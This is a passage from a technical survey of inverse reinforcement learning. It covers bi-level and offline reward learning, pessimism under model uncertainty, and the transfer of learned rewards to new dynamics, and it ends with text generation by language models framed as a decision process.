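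The BISIRL algorithm reverses the usual nesting. The inner problem fits the expert's reward to the latest interactions by maximum likelihood. The outer problem adjusts a second reward function, which guides the learner's behaviour, to maximize the learner's performance on its true objective. Each outer step produces new interactions, which the inner problem then uses as data. The average squared gradient of the outer objective falls as 1/√K over K outer steps.

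In four simulated settings, BISIRL's final rewards were within about 5% of those from a method that was given both true rewards. In a navigation task with a person and a robot, the learner scored −21.1 with BISIRL, −20.2 with the method given the true rewards, and −101.5 with ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, which used demonstrations from before the learner had adapted.

Mao and colleagues make no claim about how many demonstrations this saves. The outer problem also rewards the learner for pursuing its own goal, not for finding out what the expert would do in unfamiliar situations. If opening an unusual door would be informative but would slow the robot down, BISIRL does not directly reward opening it.

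### Demonstrations from the wrong mix of states

Methods that match occupancy measures assume that the recordings show how often the expert visits each state. This assumption fails if, for example, a driving instructor spends most of a recorded lesson on difficult junctions. A learner that matches the recordings would then seek out difficult junctions more often than the instructor does in normal driving.

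Doko and colleagues show that this can happen even when the demonstrations include the right action for every state. In their two-state example, the dataset contains each state once, although the expert spends more time in one than the other. GAIL and an older matching method both rank another policy above the expert's because it divides its visits more evenly between the two states.

ROIL uses the recorded actions but not the frequencies of the states. It considers every policy that agrees with the recorded actions and every linear reward of limited size, then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to any of these possible experts. In a 40-by-40 grid world, where a randomly moving agent determined which states the expert labelled, ROIL worked well, but the older matching method did not reliably improve with more data.

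ROIL recovers the expert's policy exactly if the demonstrations cover every state, but one missing state can remove this guarantee. Suppose the first decision leads to either a good state or a bad one, and the dataset shows only what the expert does in the good state. Because ROIL ignores how often states appear in the data, it has no evidence about the first decision and chooses each option half the time. A method that matches frequencies would infer that the expert goes to the good state, since it appears in many recordings. Ignoring frequencies protects the learner from misleading data but also discards useful evidence. ROIL also works only with finite tables of states and actions.

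*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keeps behaviour cloning but changes how much each demonstrated state counts. Its method, DrilDICE, gives more weight to states where the current policy makes mistakes. The weights must stay close to the original data and describe visits that some policy could produce. Without the second restriction, the method could put nearly all the weight on a state that no policy visits often.

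In a grid of four rooms, the researchers raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, cloning averaged 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0. In the worst quarter of runs, cloning scored 55.3 and DrilDICE 80.2. DrilDICE also had the highest average in 17 of 18 tests on three simulated robots with similarly unbalanced data.

Reweighting can't make up for states that are almost absent from the data. In another test, Seo and colleagues sampled the demonstrations unevenly over time. When most of the data for the Half-Cheetah robot came from early in the expert's runs, DrilDICE scored 77.1 and cloning 72.7. When most of it came from late in the runs, the scores fell to 5.7 and 2.4, probably because the data included too few examples of how to get started.

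## What can be learned from fixed data, without trying policies in the environment?

In the robot tests, inverse reinforcement learning worked with a single demonstration because the learner could practise in a simulator. A hospital can't let a learner try treatments on patients, and many other tasks have no accurate simulator. An offline learner must use fixed data, usually a small set of demonstrations and a larger set of transitions from other policies. Each transition is a state, an action and the state that followed.

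Most offline methods estimate a dynamics model from the transitions and then solve the inner problem in that model. This adds a second source of error, besides the shortage of demonstrations, because a mistake about where actions lead changes which reward best explains the expert's behavior.

### How errors in the model pass into the reward

In the earlier flat, a robot could go from the hall to the charger over a carpet, for a reward of −4, or through the kitchen, for −1 per move. With λ = 1 and β = 0.9, it crossed the carpet 9% of the time. Suppose the learner knows every reward except the carpet's, but its model wrongly predicts that half of all crossings fail and leave the robot in the hall. The learner then attributes part of the expert's avoidance of the carpet to the risk of failure, and infers a reward of −3.27 instead of −4. This reward and the wrong model together fit the expert's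 behavior perfectly, so the learner can't detect the mistake from the fit. A policy trained on this reward in the real flat would cross the carpet 17% of the time.

Planning makes such errors worse, because the best policy in a model uses any shortcut the model wrongly predicts. In the building with the corridor and the side room, suppose the model predicts that the door at square 5 opens straight onto the charger. Going through the door then seems worth −1, while continuing along the corridor is worth −4.10. To explain why the expert walks past the door, the learner has to lower the reward for using it from −1 to below −4.10.

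### Fitting the reward inside a cautious model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, address this problem with a two-stage method called Offline ML-IRL. The first stage trains several neural networks on the transitions. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a covariance matrix Σᵢ that describes how widely the next state might vary. Together the networks form the estimated model P̂. They also supply a penalty, for example

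U(s,a) = −maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖,

which is large if any network predicts a wide spread.

The second stage is the usual bi-level problem inside this model. The outer problem maximises the likelihood L(θ) of the expert's actions under π_θ, and π_θ is the policy that maximises

E_π,P̂ [ Σ βᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) + U(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

With a penalty of −4 at the door, the imaginary shortcut is worth −5, so the expert's choice makes sense without any change to the door's reward.

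This is a form of pessimism, which means assuming that poorly known options are bad. Jiang and Xie explain it with a choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. A pessimistic learner ranks the options by the lower ends of their confidence intervals. It therefore prefers an option that averaged 0.7 over a thousand trials to one that averaged 0.9 over three, because the higher average may be due to luck.

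The penalty can also distort the reward. Only the sum of r and U affects the policy, so if the expert often passes through a place where the model is uncertain, fitting can raise the reward there to cancel the penalty. A new policy trained on r alone would then be rewarded too much for going there.

Offline ML-IRL solves this problem with the earlier single-loop algorithm, but generates the learner's trajectories in the model. Its convergence bound has an extra term for errors in the estimate of Q. With a linear reward, any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum of the objective that the algorithm optimises.

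### What the error bound covers

That objective differs slightly from the likelihood. In the earlier derivation, the value the learner expected after each step cancelled, on average, against the value of the state the expert actually reached. Offline, the expected values come from P̂ and the expert's next states come from the true dynamics P, so the cancellation leaves a remainder:

L(θ) = L̂(θ) + β/(1 − β) · E_d_E [ Σ V_θ(s′) ( P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ) ].

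The average is over the expert's occupancy measure d_E, and the sum runs over next states s′. L̂(θ) is the expert's expected total of rewards and penalties minus the soft value of the starting state. The algorithm maximises L̂. If no soft value exceeds a constant C_v in size, then

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ β C_v/(1 − β) · E_d_E [ ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ],

where the last factor adds up the errors in the predicted probabilities. If the model gives a move a 0.85 chance of success when the true chance is 0.9, and failure has only one possible outcome, the errors add up to 0.1.

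Errors at state-action pairs the expert never visits don't enter this bound. Zeng and colleagues use it to calculate how many transitions are enough for finite tables. Let Ω be the set of pairs the expert visits and S_E the set of states it visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward's likelihood is within ε of the best possible if the number of transitions is at least

4β² C_v² c² |Ω| |S_E| / ((1 − β)² ε²) · ln(|Ω|/δ),

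where c depends on δ, and every pair in Ω has its share of the data. In the corridor, |Ω| and |S_E| are both 10, so their product is 100. Covering the whole building, with nearly 400 pairs and 100 states, would raise the product to about 40,000. The formula is also very sensitive to the discount factor. Soft values can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − β), so going from β = 0.9 to β = 0.99 can multiply the requirement by about 12,000.

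This result makes it possible to compute the likelihood accurately without collecting transitions everywhere. The reward can still be wrong outside the expert's region, because L(θ) itself uses a policy that is optimal in the estimated, penalised model. L and L̂ therefore share the model's mistakes about places the expert never goes. In the example with the imaginary shortcut, the model is perfect along the corridor and the bound is zero, but without a penalty the learner still fits a reward for the door that is wrong by more than 3.

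The theorem bounds only the loss in likelihood, although *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* summarises it as a bound on the squared error of the reward. If the expert is soft-optimal in the penalised model for some reward in the class, the bound also guarantees that the learned policy is close to the expert's in the states the expert visits. The sample size counts only transitions, and L(θ) is an average over unlimited demonstrations.

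### Results on recorded robot data

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning. For each simulated robot, the "medium" data come from a partly trained controller, the "medium-replay" data from the practice runs that produced it, and the "medium-expert" data from a mixture of that controller and an expert. The learner also received what the paper counts as 5,000 expert demonstrations. The table gives average total rewards over six training runs:

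| Robot and transition data | Offline ML-IRL | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,512 |
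| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Walker, medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 5,384 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

ValueDICE is an imitation method that uses recorded data to match how often the expert visits each state and action. Both ValueDICE and behaviour cloning were trained only on the expert demonstrations, so their scores don't depend on the transition data.

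Offline ML-IRL had the highest score in all six tests on HalfCheetah and Walker. With medium-expert data, it reached 92% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah. It never came first on Hopper, and with medium data it came last there, behind behaviour cloning. Its scores in that test had a standard deviation of 717, so the difference of 348 from behaviour cloning may be chance. But the test provides no evidence that the extra transitions and more complicated method helped.

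The paper links the strong medium-expert results to better coverage of the expert's region, as the theorem predicts. The Hopper results fit this explanation, as do those on HalfCheetah, where the score rose from 63% to 92% of the expert's. On Walker, however, the medium-expert data made little difference.

Zeng and colleagues also used the reward learned with the medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm trained on those labels did about as well as Offline ML-IRL had on the medium-replay data, so the learned reward works on other recordings of the same robot.

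*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later reported better results than Offline ML-IRL on versions of these tasks with random rewards, and noted that Offline ML-IRL needs additional non-expert data.

### Putting the caution into the reward

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies pessimism to the reward itself. It fits the reward by maximum entropy in the estimated model, but also weights each recorded state-action pair, whichever dataset it comes from. Pairs with low model uncertainty can get a positive weight, which raises their reward. If the model's uncertainty about an expert pair exceeds a threshold u, the pair gets a negative weight that cancels the demonstration.

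These weights can steer the learner away from the expert. Suppose the model's uncertainty is too high for 60% of the expert's pairs. CLARE drops those pairs from the behaviour it tries to match and spreads their 60% share evenly over all recorded pairs with low uncertainty. If most of these come from a worse controller, the learner mostly imitates that controller. Zeng and colleagues explain CLARE's low scores in their tests in a similar way, saying that CLARE matches the behaviour in the combined data when expert data are a small part of the total.

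The guarantee for CLARE bounds the loss in true return. Its model-error term is 2β/(1 − β) times the model's average error over the state-action pairs that the learned policy visits in the model. Two further terms cover the mismatch with the recorded demonstrations and the sampling error in those demonstrations. The return guarantee therefore requires the model to be accurate wherever the learned policy goes, while the likelihood requires accuracy only where the expert goes, and these requirements coincide only if the learned policy stays where the expert went.

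Yue and colleagues obtained much better results for CLARE in their own tests, which used 10,000 recorded steps per task. CLARE scored highest of the six methods in 11 of 12 tests. With half expert and half random data, it scored 2,874 on Walker, against 257 for IQ-Learn and 18 for behaviour cloning. With expert data alone, it reached less than half the expert's score on HalfCheetah.

One rival method combined ordinary maximum-entropy fitting with a pessimistic model-based planner, and it scored close to zero or below in most tests. Offline ML-IRL has much the same design but uses a different planner, and it did well on other data. Implementation details and datasets may therefore matter as much as where a method applies its pessimism.

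A lower threshold u, which makes CLARE more cautious, generally improved its results, but the effect varied between tasks. Yue and colleagues recommend tuning u, which is awkward offline because the obvious way to compare two settings is to run the resulting policies in the environment.

### Learning without a model of the dynamics

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, does without both a dynamics model and a separate policy. The inner problem fits Q directly to the recorded transitions, using the soft Bellman equation and a penalty from conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method. The penalty is a constant times the average of

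log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)

over the recorded pairs, where the sum runs over all actions b. It pushes down the values of actions that are missing from the data. It also equals −log π(a|s) for the softmax policy, which makes it a behaviour cloning loss. If the dataset mixes the expert's actions with those of a worse controller, the penalty favours both.

The outer step can't follow the likelihood gradient, because once Q is fixed the likelihood no longer depends on the reward. Park instead fits the reward by regression to Q(s,a) − β log Σ exp Q(s′,b), which is IQ-Learn's formula with the recorded next state in place of an average over next states. The preference for recorded actions therefore affects the reward through the penalty in the inner problem. The convergence proof assumes that each round of updates brings any two candidate rewards closer together, and it analyses exact likelihood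 maximisation instead of this regression, so it doesn't show that the algorithm Park ran will converge.

With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML beat behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four simulated robots, but ValueDICE did slightly better on the fourth, HalfCheetah. Park tested each learned reward by training a policy on it in the simulator, so only the reward learning was offline. The tests didn't compare BiCQL-ML with Offline ML-IRL or CLARE, so they can't show which of these three methods is best.

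*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* traces the structure of Offline ML-IRL to a method that the economists Hotz and Miller published in 1993. Both methods estimate the dynamics first, which takes a lot of data when states have many dimensions. The lecture note presents an alternative, GLADIUS, which requires knowing the reward of one action in every state. These rewards fix the one number per state that demonstrations leave undetermined.

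GLADIUS still needs the average value of the next state. Using a single recorded next state instead biases the squared Bellman error. For example, if an action leads equally often to states worth 0 and −2, and β = 0.9, the squared error averages 0.81 even when Q is exactly right. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value and uses it to subtract this excess. It recovers rewards only for the state-action pairs that the data cover.

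*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also avoids simulated runs in a learned model. It trains each component once, on the fixed outputs of the components before it, so there is no loop between reward and policy.

### Sorting rewards into certain, possible and ruled out

These methods all return a single reward. Lazzati and colleagues instead estimate the two sets introduced earlier, the rewards that are certainly compatible with the expert and those that are possibly compatible. They prove that no learner can bound the true feasible set more tightly using the same kind of data.

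Their first algorithm, IRLO, records the expert's action in each demonstrated state and estimates the dynamics by counting. It tests a proposed reward by computing the highest and lowest value each action could have under any dynamics consistent with those counts. The number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on the required accuracy ε, because the expert is deterministic. One recording of a state shows which action the expert takes there, so the demonstrations only have to include every state the expert visits. The number of other recorded runs it needs grows as 1/ε².

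IRLO treats its estimates as exact, so it can wrongly classify a reward as certainly compatible with the expert's behavior. Suppose the expert always takes a sure payment instead of a gamble, and the proposed reward is 0.7 for the payment and 1 for winning the gamble. In the logs, the gamble succeeded six times out of ten. IRLO values the gamble at 0.6, less than the payment, and classifies the reward as certainly compatible. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, checks every success rate consistent with the data, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.9. At 0.9 the expert should have gambled, so PIRLO classifies the reward as only possibly compatible. After 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to roughly 0.57 to 0.63, and PIRLO also classifies the reward as certainly compatible.

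With high probability, even when the dataset is small, PIRLO's certain set contains only compatible rewards and its possible set contains all of them. PIRLO needs more data than IRLO to reach a given accuracy. Its bound on the data needed has an extra term that grows with the sixth power of the horizon, so doubling the length of the runs multiplies that term by 64. The term also grows as the rarest step on the expert's routes appears less often in the logs. Lazzati and colleagues have no lower bound showing that this much data is necessary.

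They suggest using PIRLO to check rewards from other sources, and tried this with highway driving data and an interpretable reward. PIRLO works only with finite tables of states and actions. For larger problems, Kim and colleagues give an offline version of their method for imperfect demonstrators. It trains a reward network and a value network, and penalises violations of the feasibility conditions.

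The graded measure of compatibility, the expert's shortfall, has the same difficulty offline. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with an example in which the expert always chooses an action that leads to a state with no reward. Another action, absent from the data, leads either to the same state or to one with a reward of 1. The shortfall is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Even with infinite data, the learner can't determine which case is right, so it can only report the best and worst cases.

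The true reward in the corridor fails the strict test. If the learner doesn't know where the door leads, the expert's shortfall under that reward could be anywhere from 0 to 2.03. A learner that tolerates a worst-case shortfall of 2.03 would accept the true reward, but would also accept rewards under which the expert really does fall short by that much.

### What pessimism costs

Pessimism does little harm when the aim is to match a good expert whose routes are well covered, but it does more when the best behaviour lies outside the data. Suppose the door does open onto the charger, but nobody in the recordings has tried it. From square 1, the route through the door is worth −4.10 and the corridor −6.13. A sufficiently pessimistic learner will always take the corridor, because it can't collect the one observation that would change its estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026)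 notes that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high. According to *A Tutorial*, an offline learner has no guarantee of doing better than the best policy in its data.

In some cases pessimism gives no guidance. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a problem in which a pessimistic learner scores each candidate answer by the lowest reward that any reward function consistent with the data would give it. Two candidates both score 0, so the learner can't pick out the good one. The same rule succeeds in another of the paper's problems when the pool of candidates is large enough.

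Pessimism about the dynamics also doesn't protect against ignorance of the reward. If the cleaning robot's logs cover every square of the side room, Offline ML-IRL's penalty can almost vanish there, even on the dangerous square. CLARE may even raise rewards in the room, because the room's squares count as recorded pairs with low uncertainty. A learner could add a penalty for being far from any demonstration, but that would also discourage it from using the safe parts of the room.

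## Does a learned reward still work when the environment changes?

The main practical argument for learning a reward instead of a policy is that the reward should still describe the task when the environment changes. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour asked whether a reward learned from one car in one city could be used to train a policy for another car in another city. This is harder than adapting to new goals or starting positions because the dynamics also change, so the same action may lead to a different state.

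A learned reward can fail in a new environment because it encodes facts about the old one. In the earlier flat, potential shaping changed the reward for going from the hall to the kitchen from −1 to 6 without changing the robot's behaviour. Now suppose the kitchen door jams, so that trying it leaves the robot in the hall. Under the true reward, the robot should cross the carpet, for a reward of −4. A robot trained on the shaped reward never leaves the hall, because it gets 6 each time it pushes the door, for a discounted total of 60 with β = 0.9. The bonus was harmless before only because the robot then received −11 for going from the kitchen to the charger.

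Transfer can also fail because the new dynamics send the robot where the expert never went. In the building with the side room, suppose someone blocks the corridor after square 5 and opens a door from the back of the room to the charger. Every route now crosses the room, but the learner still has no evidence about the dangerous square, and removing the shaping would not provide any.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

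The adversarial method AIRL deals with shaping by restricting the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the function learned by the discriminator into

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward to be transferred and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the ideal solution for g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the optimal value function plus a constant. The paper also proves a converse, that only a state-only reward can lead to the right policy under all possible dynamics. A reward for pushing at a door depends on where the door leads, but a reward for being in the kitchen doesn't.

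The state-only reward found earlier for the flat (−4 in the hall, 2.33 in the kitchen and 0 at the charger) still works when the kitchen door jams, because the robot loses 4 for each step it waits in the hall and soon takes the carpet. But if the door between the kitchen and the charger jams instead, the robot stays in the kitchen to collect the mistaken bonus of 2.33 per step. Its true return is −10, whereas crossing the carpet would have given −4.

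Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on random decision problems with 16 states and a reward in only one of them. State-only AIRL recovered this reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. A policy trained on a reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than chance. In a maze where a wall moved between training and testing, state-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. Agents trained on action-dependent rewards went back to their old route, which was now blocked.

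Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse. On the Half-Cheetah robot, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,839 with an unrestricted one. But in the earlier test with one demonstration, the state-only version of ML-IRL scored within 10% of the unrestricted version on all five robots.

### When do AIRL's rewards transfer?

AIRL's guarantee requires chains of links to join all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step. When the dynamics are deterministic, a shaping term that is the same for every action in a state must have the same potential at every state those actions lead to. The links extend this equality to all states, so the learned reward cannot contain hidden shaping.

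Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different condition,

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where P contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent rows. Their argument applies as the discount factor approaches 1. They give an example with three states, two of them dead ends, that satisfies AIRL's condition but has a rank of 1 instead of 2.

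Neither condition is enough when transitions are random. Both hold in the earlier example where every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random, yet the expert's behaviour there gives no information about a state-only reward. The rank condition can still hold because P averages over the expert's actions, while identifying the reward depends on how the effects of those actions differ.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large state spaces. They draw the rows of P at random and prove that, as the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I is zero and the others approach 1. A second singular value near zero would mean that the matrix almost fails the condition. In such a random matrix, though, each state leads to every other with probability around 1/|S|.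 That is closer to the uninformative example than to a maze, where a robot can move only to neighbouring squares. The proof also allows for a limited number of obstacles, but in simulated mazes the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

Both papers found that AIRL imitated faster and better when its policy was trained with soft actor-critic, which reuses old data, than with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses data only from the current policy. But the reward learned with soft actor-critic transferred badly, so good imitation is poor evidence that a reward will transfer. Both papers recommend PPO for learning the reward and soft actor-critic for training the new policy. Zhang and Zhou attribute the poor transfer to the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the extra variance from reusing data.

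### The disabled Ant

The best-known test of reward transfer uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The expert demonstrations show an intact robot running forwards, and the new policy must move a robot whose two front legs are shrunken and disabled. In the 2017 experiments, a GAIL policy carried over unchanged scored −59 and didn't move forwards. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130. It turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs, which no demonstration had shown.

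*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* repeated the test with a single demonstration and more methods. It also tried learning the reward directly on the disabled robot, using the demonstration from the intact one:

| Method | Reward learned on the intact robot, then transferred | Reward learned on the disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1 | −12 |
| AIRL | 130 | −5 |
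| f-IRL | 156 | 189 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 188 | 222 |
| True reward | 320 | 320 |

IQ-Learn's failure is expected because it calculates its reward from Q, which depends on the old dynamics. The ranking of the other methods is less certain. AIRL's transfer score of 130.3 is identical to the 2017 figure, so it was probably copied, and the 2017 experiments used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

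A policy trained on ML-IRL's transferred reward scored 59% as high as one trained on the true reward. So a reward learned from one demonstration contained enough about the task to produce a useful new gait, but the policy was still far from the best available. The test doesn't show why, but there are several possible explanations. The disabled robot gets into positions that the intact one never did, so the reward there may be an extrapolation. The state-only restriction may exclude part of the true reward, or some shaping may remain. The reward may also be hard to train on from scratch even with the intact robot, as in the retraining tests described earlier.

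In the last column, learning the reward on the disabled robot closed about a quarter of ML-IRL's gap without any new demonstrations. Training may have corrected the reward in the positions the disabled robot reaches, or the gain may have come from training the policy and reward together, which often gives better scores than training on a frozen reward. Retraining on the intact robot with the frozen reward would help separate these explanations, and collecting demonstrations from more varied starting positions would show how much coverage matters.

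### Learning from several environments

A learner can use two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics, instead of restricting the reward. Perfect knowledge of both policies can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this result can be misleading when the data are finite.

One example has two rooms, and the expert receives a reward of 1 for each step in the second room. In the first environment, the expert's actions don't affect where it goes. In the second, one action in the first room makes it slightly more likely to stay there. The two environments satisfy the exact condition for identifying the reward, however slight this effect is. But if the effect is very slight, the experts' behaviour is also almost optimal under the opposite reward, which penalises being in the second room, so a learner with limited data could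 choose that reward. In a third environment, where the agent can stay in the second room, the best policy earns 9.5 on average with β = 0.9, ignoring entropy bonuses. A policy trained on the opposite reward earns 5.

The two environments must therefore differ by enough, and the paper measures this with an angle. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that count as potential shaping. The angle θ between the two sets is zero if some change, other than adding a constant, counts as shaping in both. It is at most 90 degrees. Suppose each expert falls short of the optimum by at most ε̂ under the learned reward. Then a policy trained on that reward in any new environment falls short under the true reward by at most

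ε = ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the entropy bonus, the discount factor and how often the agent visits each state. The theorem sets no minimum angle above zero, but small angles are expensive. Compared with 90 degrees, an angle of 10 degrees requires ε̂ to be 66 times smaller. The number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε̂², so this takes about 4,300 times as many.

With only one expert, the paper guarantees transfer to environments whose dynamics are close to the original's, provided the largest angle between the two sets of shaping terms is small.

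The proof assumes state coverage, meaning that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency ν. Starting some runs in every state would ensure this. The bound on ε is proportional to 1/ν². In a building with 100 squares, ν can be at most 1/100 because the frequencies add up to 1, so 1/ν² is at least 10,000. If no run starts in the side room and the expert never enters it, the assumption fails and the theorem offers no protection from the dangerous square.

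Even with full coverage, the guarantee is far too loose to use directly. For 100 states, four actions, β = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the published bound on ε is more than 10²⁴ times ε̂, even at the best possible angle. Using Tsallis entropy instead reduces the factor to about 10¹⁶. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and cover the worst case.

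Their experiments support the role of the angle. In a grid world, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two experts' dynamics differ more, and the learned reward then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with no wind and rearranged controls. These tests used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert.

### Solving both environments together

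Often the learner has only one expert and some recorded transitions from the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use these transitions. The modular approach estimates the reward from data from the original environment, then holds it fixed while solving the Bellman equation of the new one. The coupled approach solves the equations of both environments as one problem.

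An example with one unknown shows why coupling can help. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, but the first stage stops at 9.5. The modular approach carries this error of 0.5 into the new environment. The error can be corrected, because putting 9.5 into the right-hand side gives 9.55, and dividing the difference of 0.05 by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5. The coupled approach in effect builds this correction into the equation for the new environment. With many states, it attaches a multiplier to each source equation that reflects how much an error there would affect the new policy's value, so small errors in solving the source equations cancel to first order.

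The correction can't fix errors in the source equation. If sampling error in the transition data turns 0.9 into 0.89, both approaches target 9.09 instead of 10. Hao and colleagues find that both approaches retain this kind of error, as well as sampling error from the new environment. Their experiments with a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the predicted advantage of the coupled approach.

Both approaches also need someone to specify the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. This determines the one number per state that demonstrations leave undetermined, as the known rewards do in GLADIUS. If the specification is wrong, the coupled approach estimates the wrong reward more accurately. The coupled approach's error bound also requires the source data to cover the state-action pairs that the best policy in the new environment visits. The coefficient that measures this coverage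 is infinite if that policy enters a room the expert never visited.

### Transferring a reward between similar states

Another response is to define the reward on features that stay the same when the dynamics change. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) illustrates this with Ant robots that have different pairs of legs disabled. The robots' legs move differently, but their torsos move in much the same way, so a reward for torso movement could work for all of them.

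Gui and Doshi's method, TraIRL, learns a shared representation of states from demonstrations in at least two source tasks. One neural network compresses states from all the tasks into a short code, and a separate network for each task reconstructs the original states. A discriminator also pushes the first network to produce codes that distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's. The reward depends only on the code and can train a policy in a new task without further demonstrations. Gui and Doshi report successful transfer in standard control tasks and in simulations of robots that assist people.

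Gui and Doshi count a reward as transferable if the best behaviour in the new task has nearly the same distribution of compressed codes as the behaviour learned in the source tasks. This definition works for a robot that must move its torso as before but with different legs. If the best policy must do something that looks new even in the compressed code, the definition excludes the case, and the source demonstrations can't show whether the reward is right.

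*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses two codes, one for the dynamics and one for the goal, and trains each not to depend on what the other represents. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot walking on ice, walking on grass and running on grass, and the new task is to run on ice, a combination missing from the demonstrations. The reward for a state is its similarity to the average expert state on ice plus its similarity to the average expert state when running.

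The comparison takes place within phases of the task, such as standing, walking and running, and the environment must supply the phase labels. ConTraIRL also uses a few expert states from the new task, so it doesn't rely on transfer alone. These states matter because running on ice may require postures that appear in none of the other demonstrations. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the two codes separate perfectly and that some policy can match both sets of expert behaviour at once. In tests, ConTraIRL had the highest normalised return on all four simulated control tasks and improved returns and success rates in assistive robotics.

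### Averaging over the remaining rewards

Without a second environment or a useful representation, the learner still has to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and most algorithms do so more or less arbitrarily. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* recommends choosing the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded set of compatible rewards. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under their average, called the centroid. The learner can therefore compute the centroid once and train a policy on it. The paper gives a formula for the centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from recorded demonstrations alone.

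The answer depends on which rewards are averaged. Drawing every reward uniformly between −1 and 1 favours some policies before the learner has seen any data, even though it seems neutral. Suppose a robot can enter a room with one possible activity or a room with two, and only the activities carry rewards. The best of the three activities is in the second room two times out of three, so an expert is twice as likely to go there as to the first room. The paper instead builds its sets of rewards so that every deterministic policy starts with equal weight.

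Weighting policies equally is also an assumption, and someone might reasonably expect experts to prefer rooms with more options. In states the expert never visits, the centroid mostly reflects the chosen set of rewards, because the demonstrations rule out few of them.

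## Does the limit apply to language models trained on demonstrations?

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can collect examples of good answers. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore suits language models. However, the demonstrations' coverage is extremely low, because a model can write vastly more texts than any dataset contains.

### Text as a decision process

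Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a Markov decision process. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The dynamics are known and deterministic because each action adds its token to the end of the text, but the reward is not given.

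Several of the earlier difficulties therefore disappear. The learner doesn't have to estimate the dynamics, and it can practise as much as its computing budget allows. The transitions are deterministic, so the likelihood and min-max losses agree even on finite data. If the expert is soft-optimal, its exact policy would also determine the total reward of every complete answer, up to a constant for each prompt.

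Coverage is much worse, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible sequences of 20 tokens (about 15 English words). UltraChat, a large public set of demonstrations, has 774,000 training examples. After the first few tokens of an answer to a new prompt, a model is almost always in a state that no demonstration contains, so the ordinary coverage coefficient is infinite for any useful policy.

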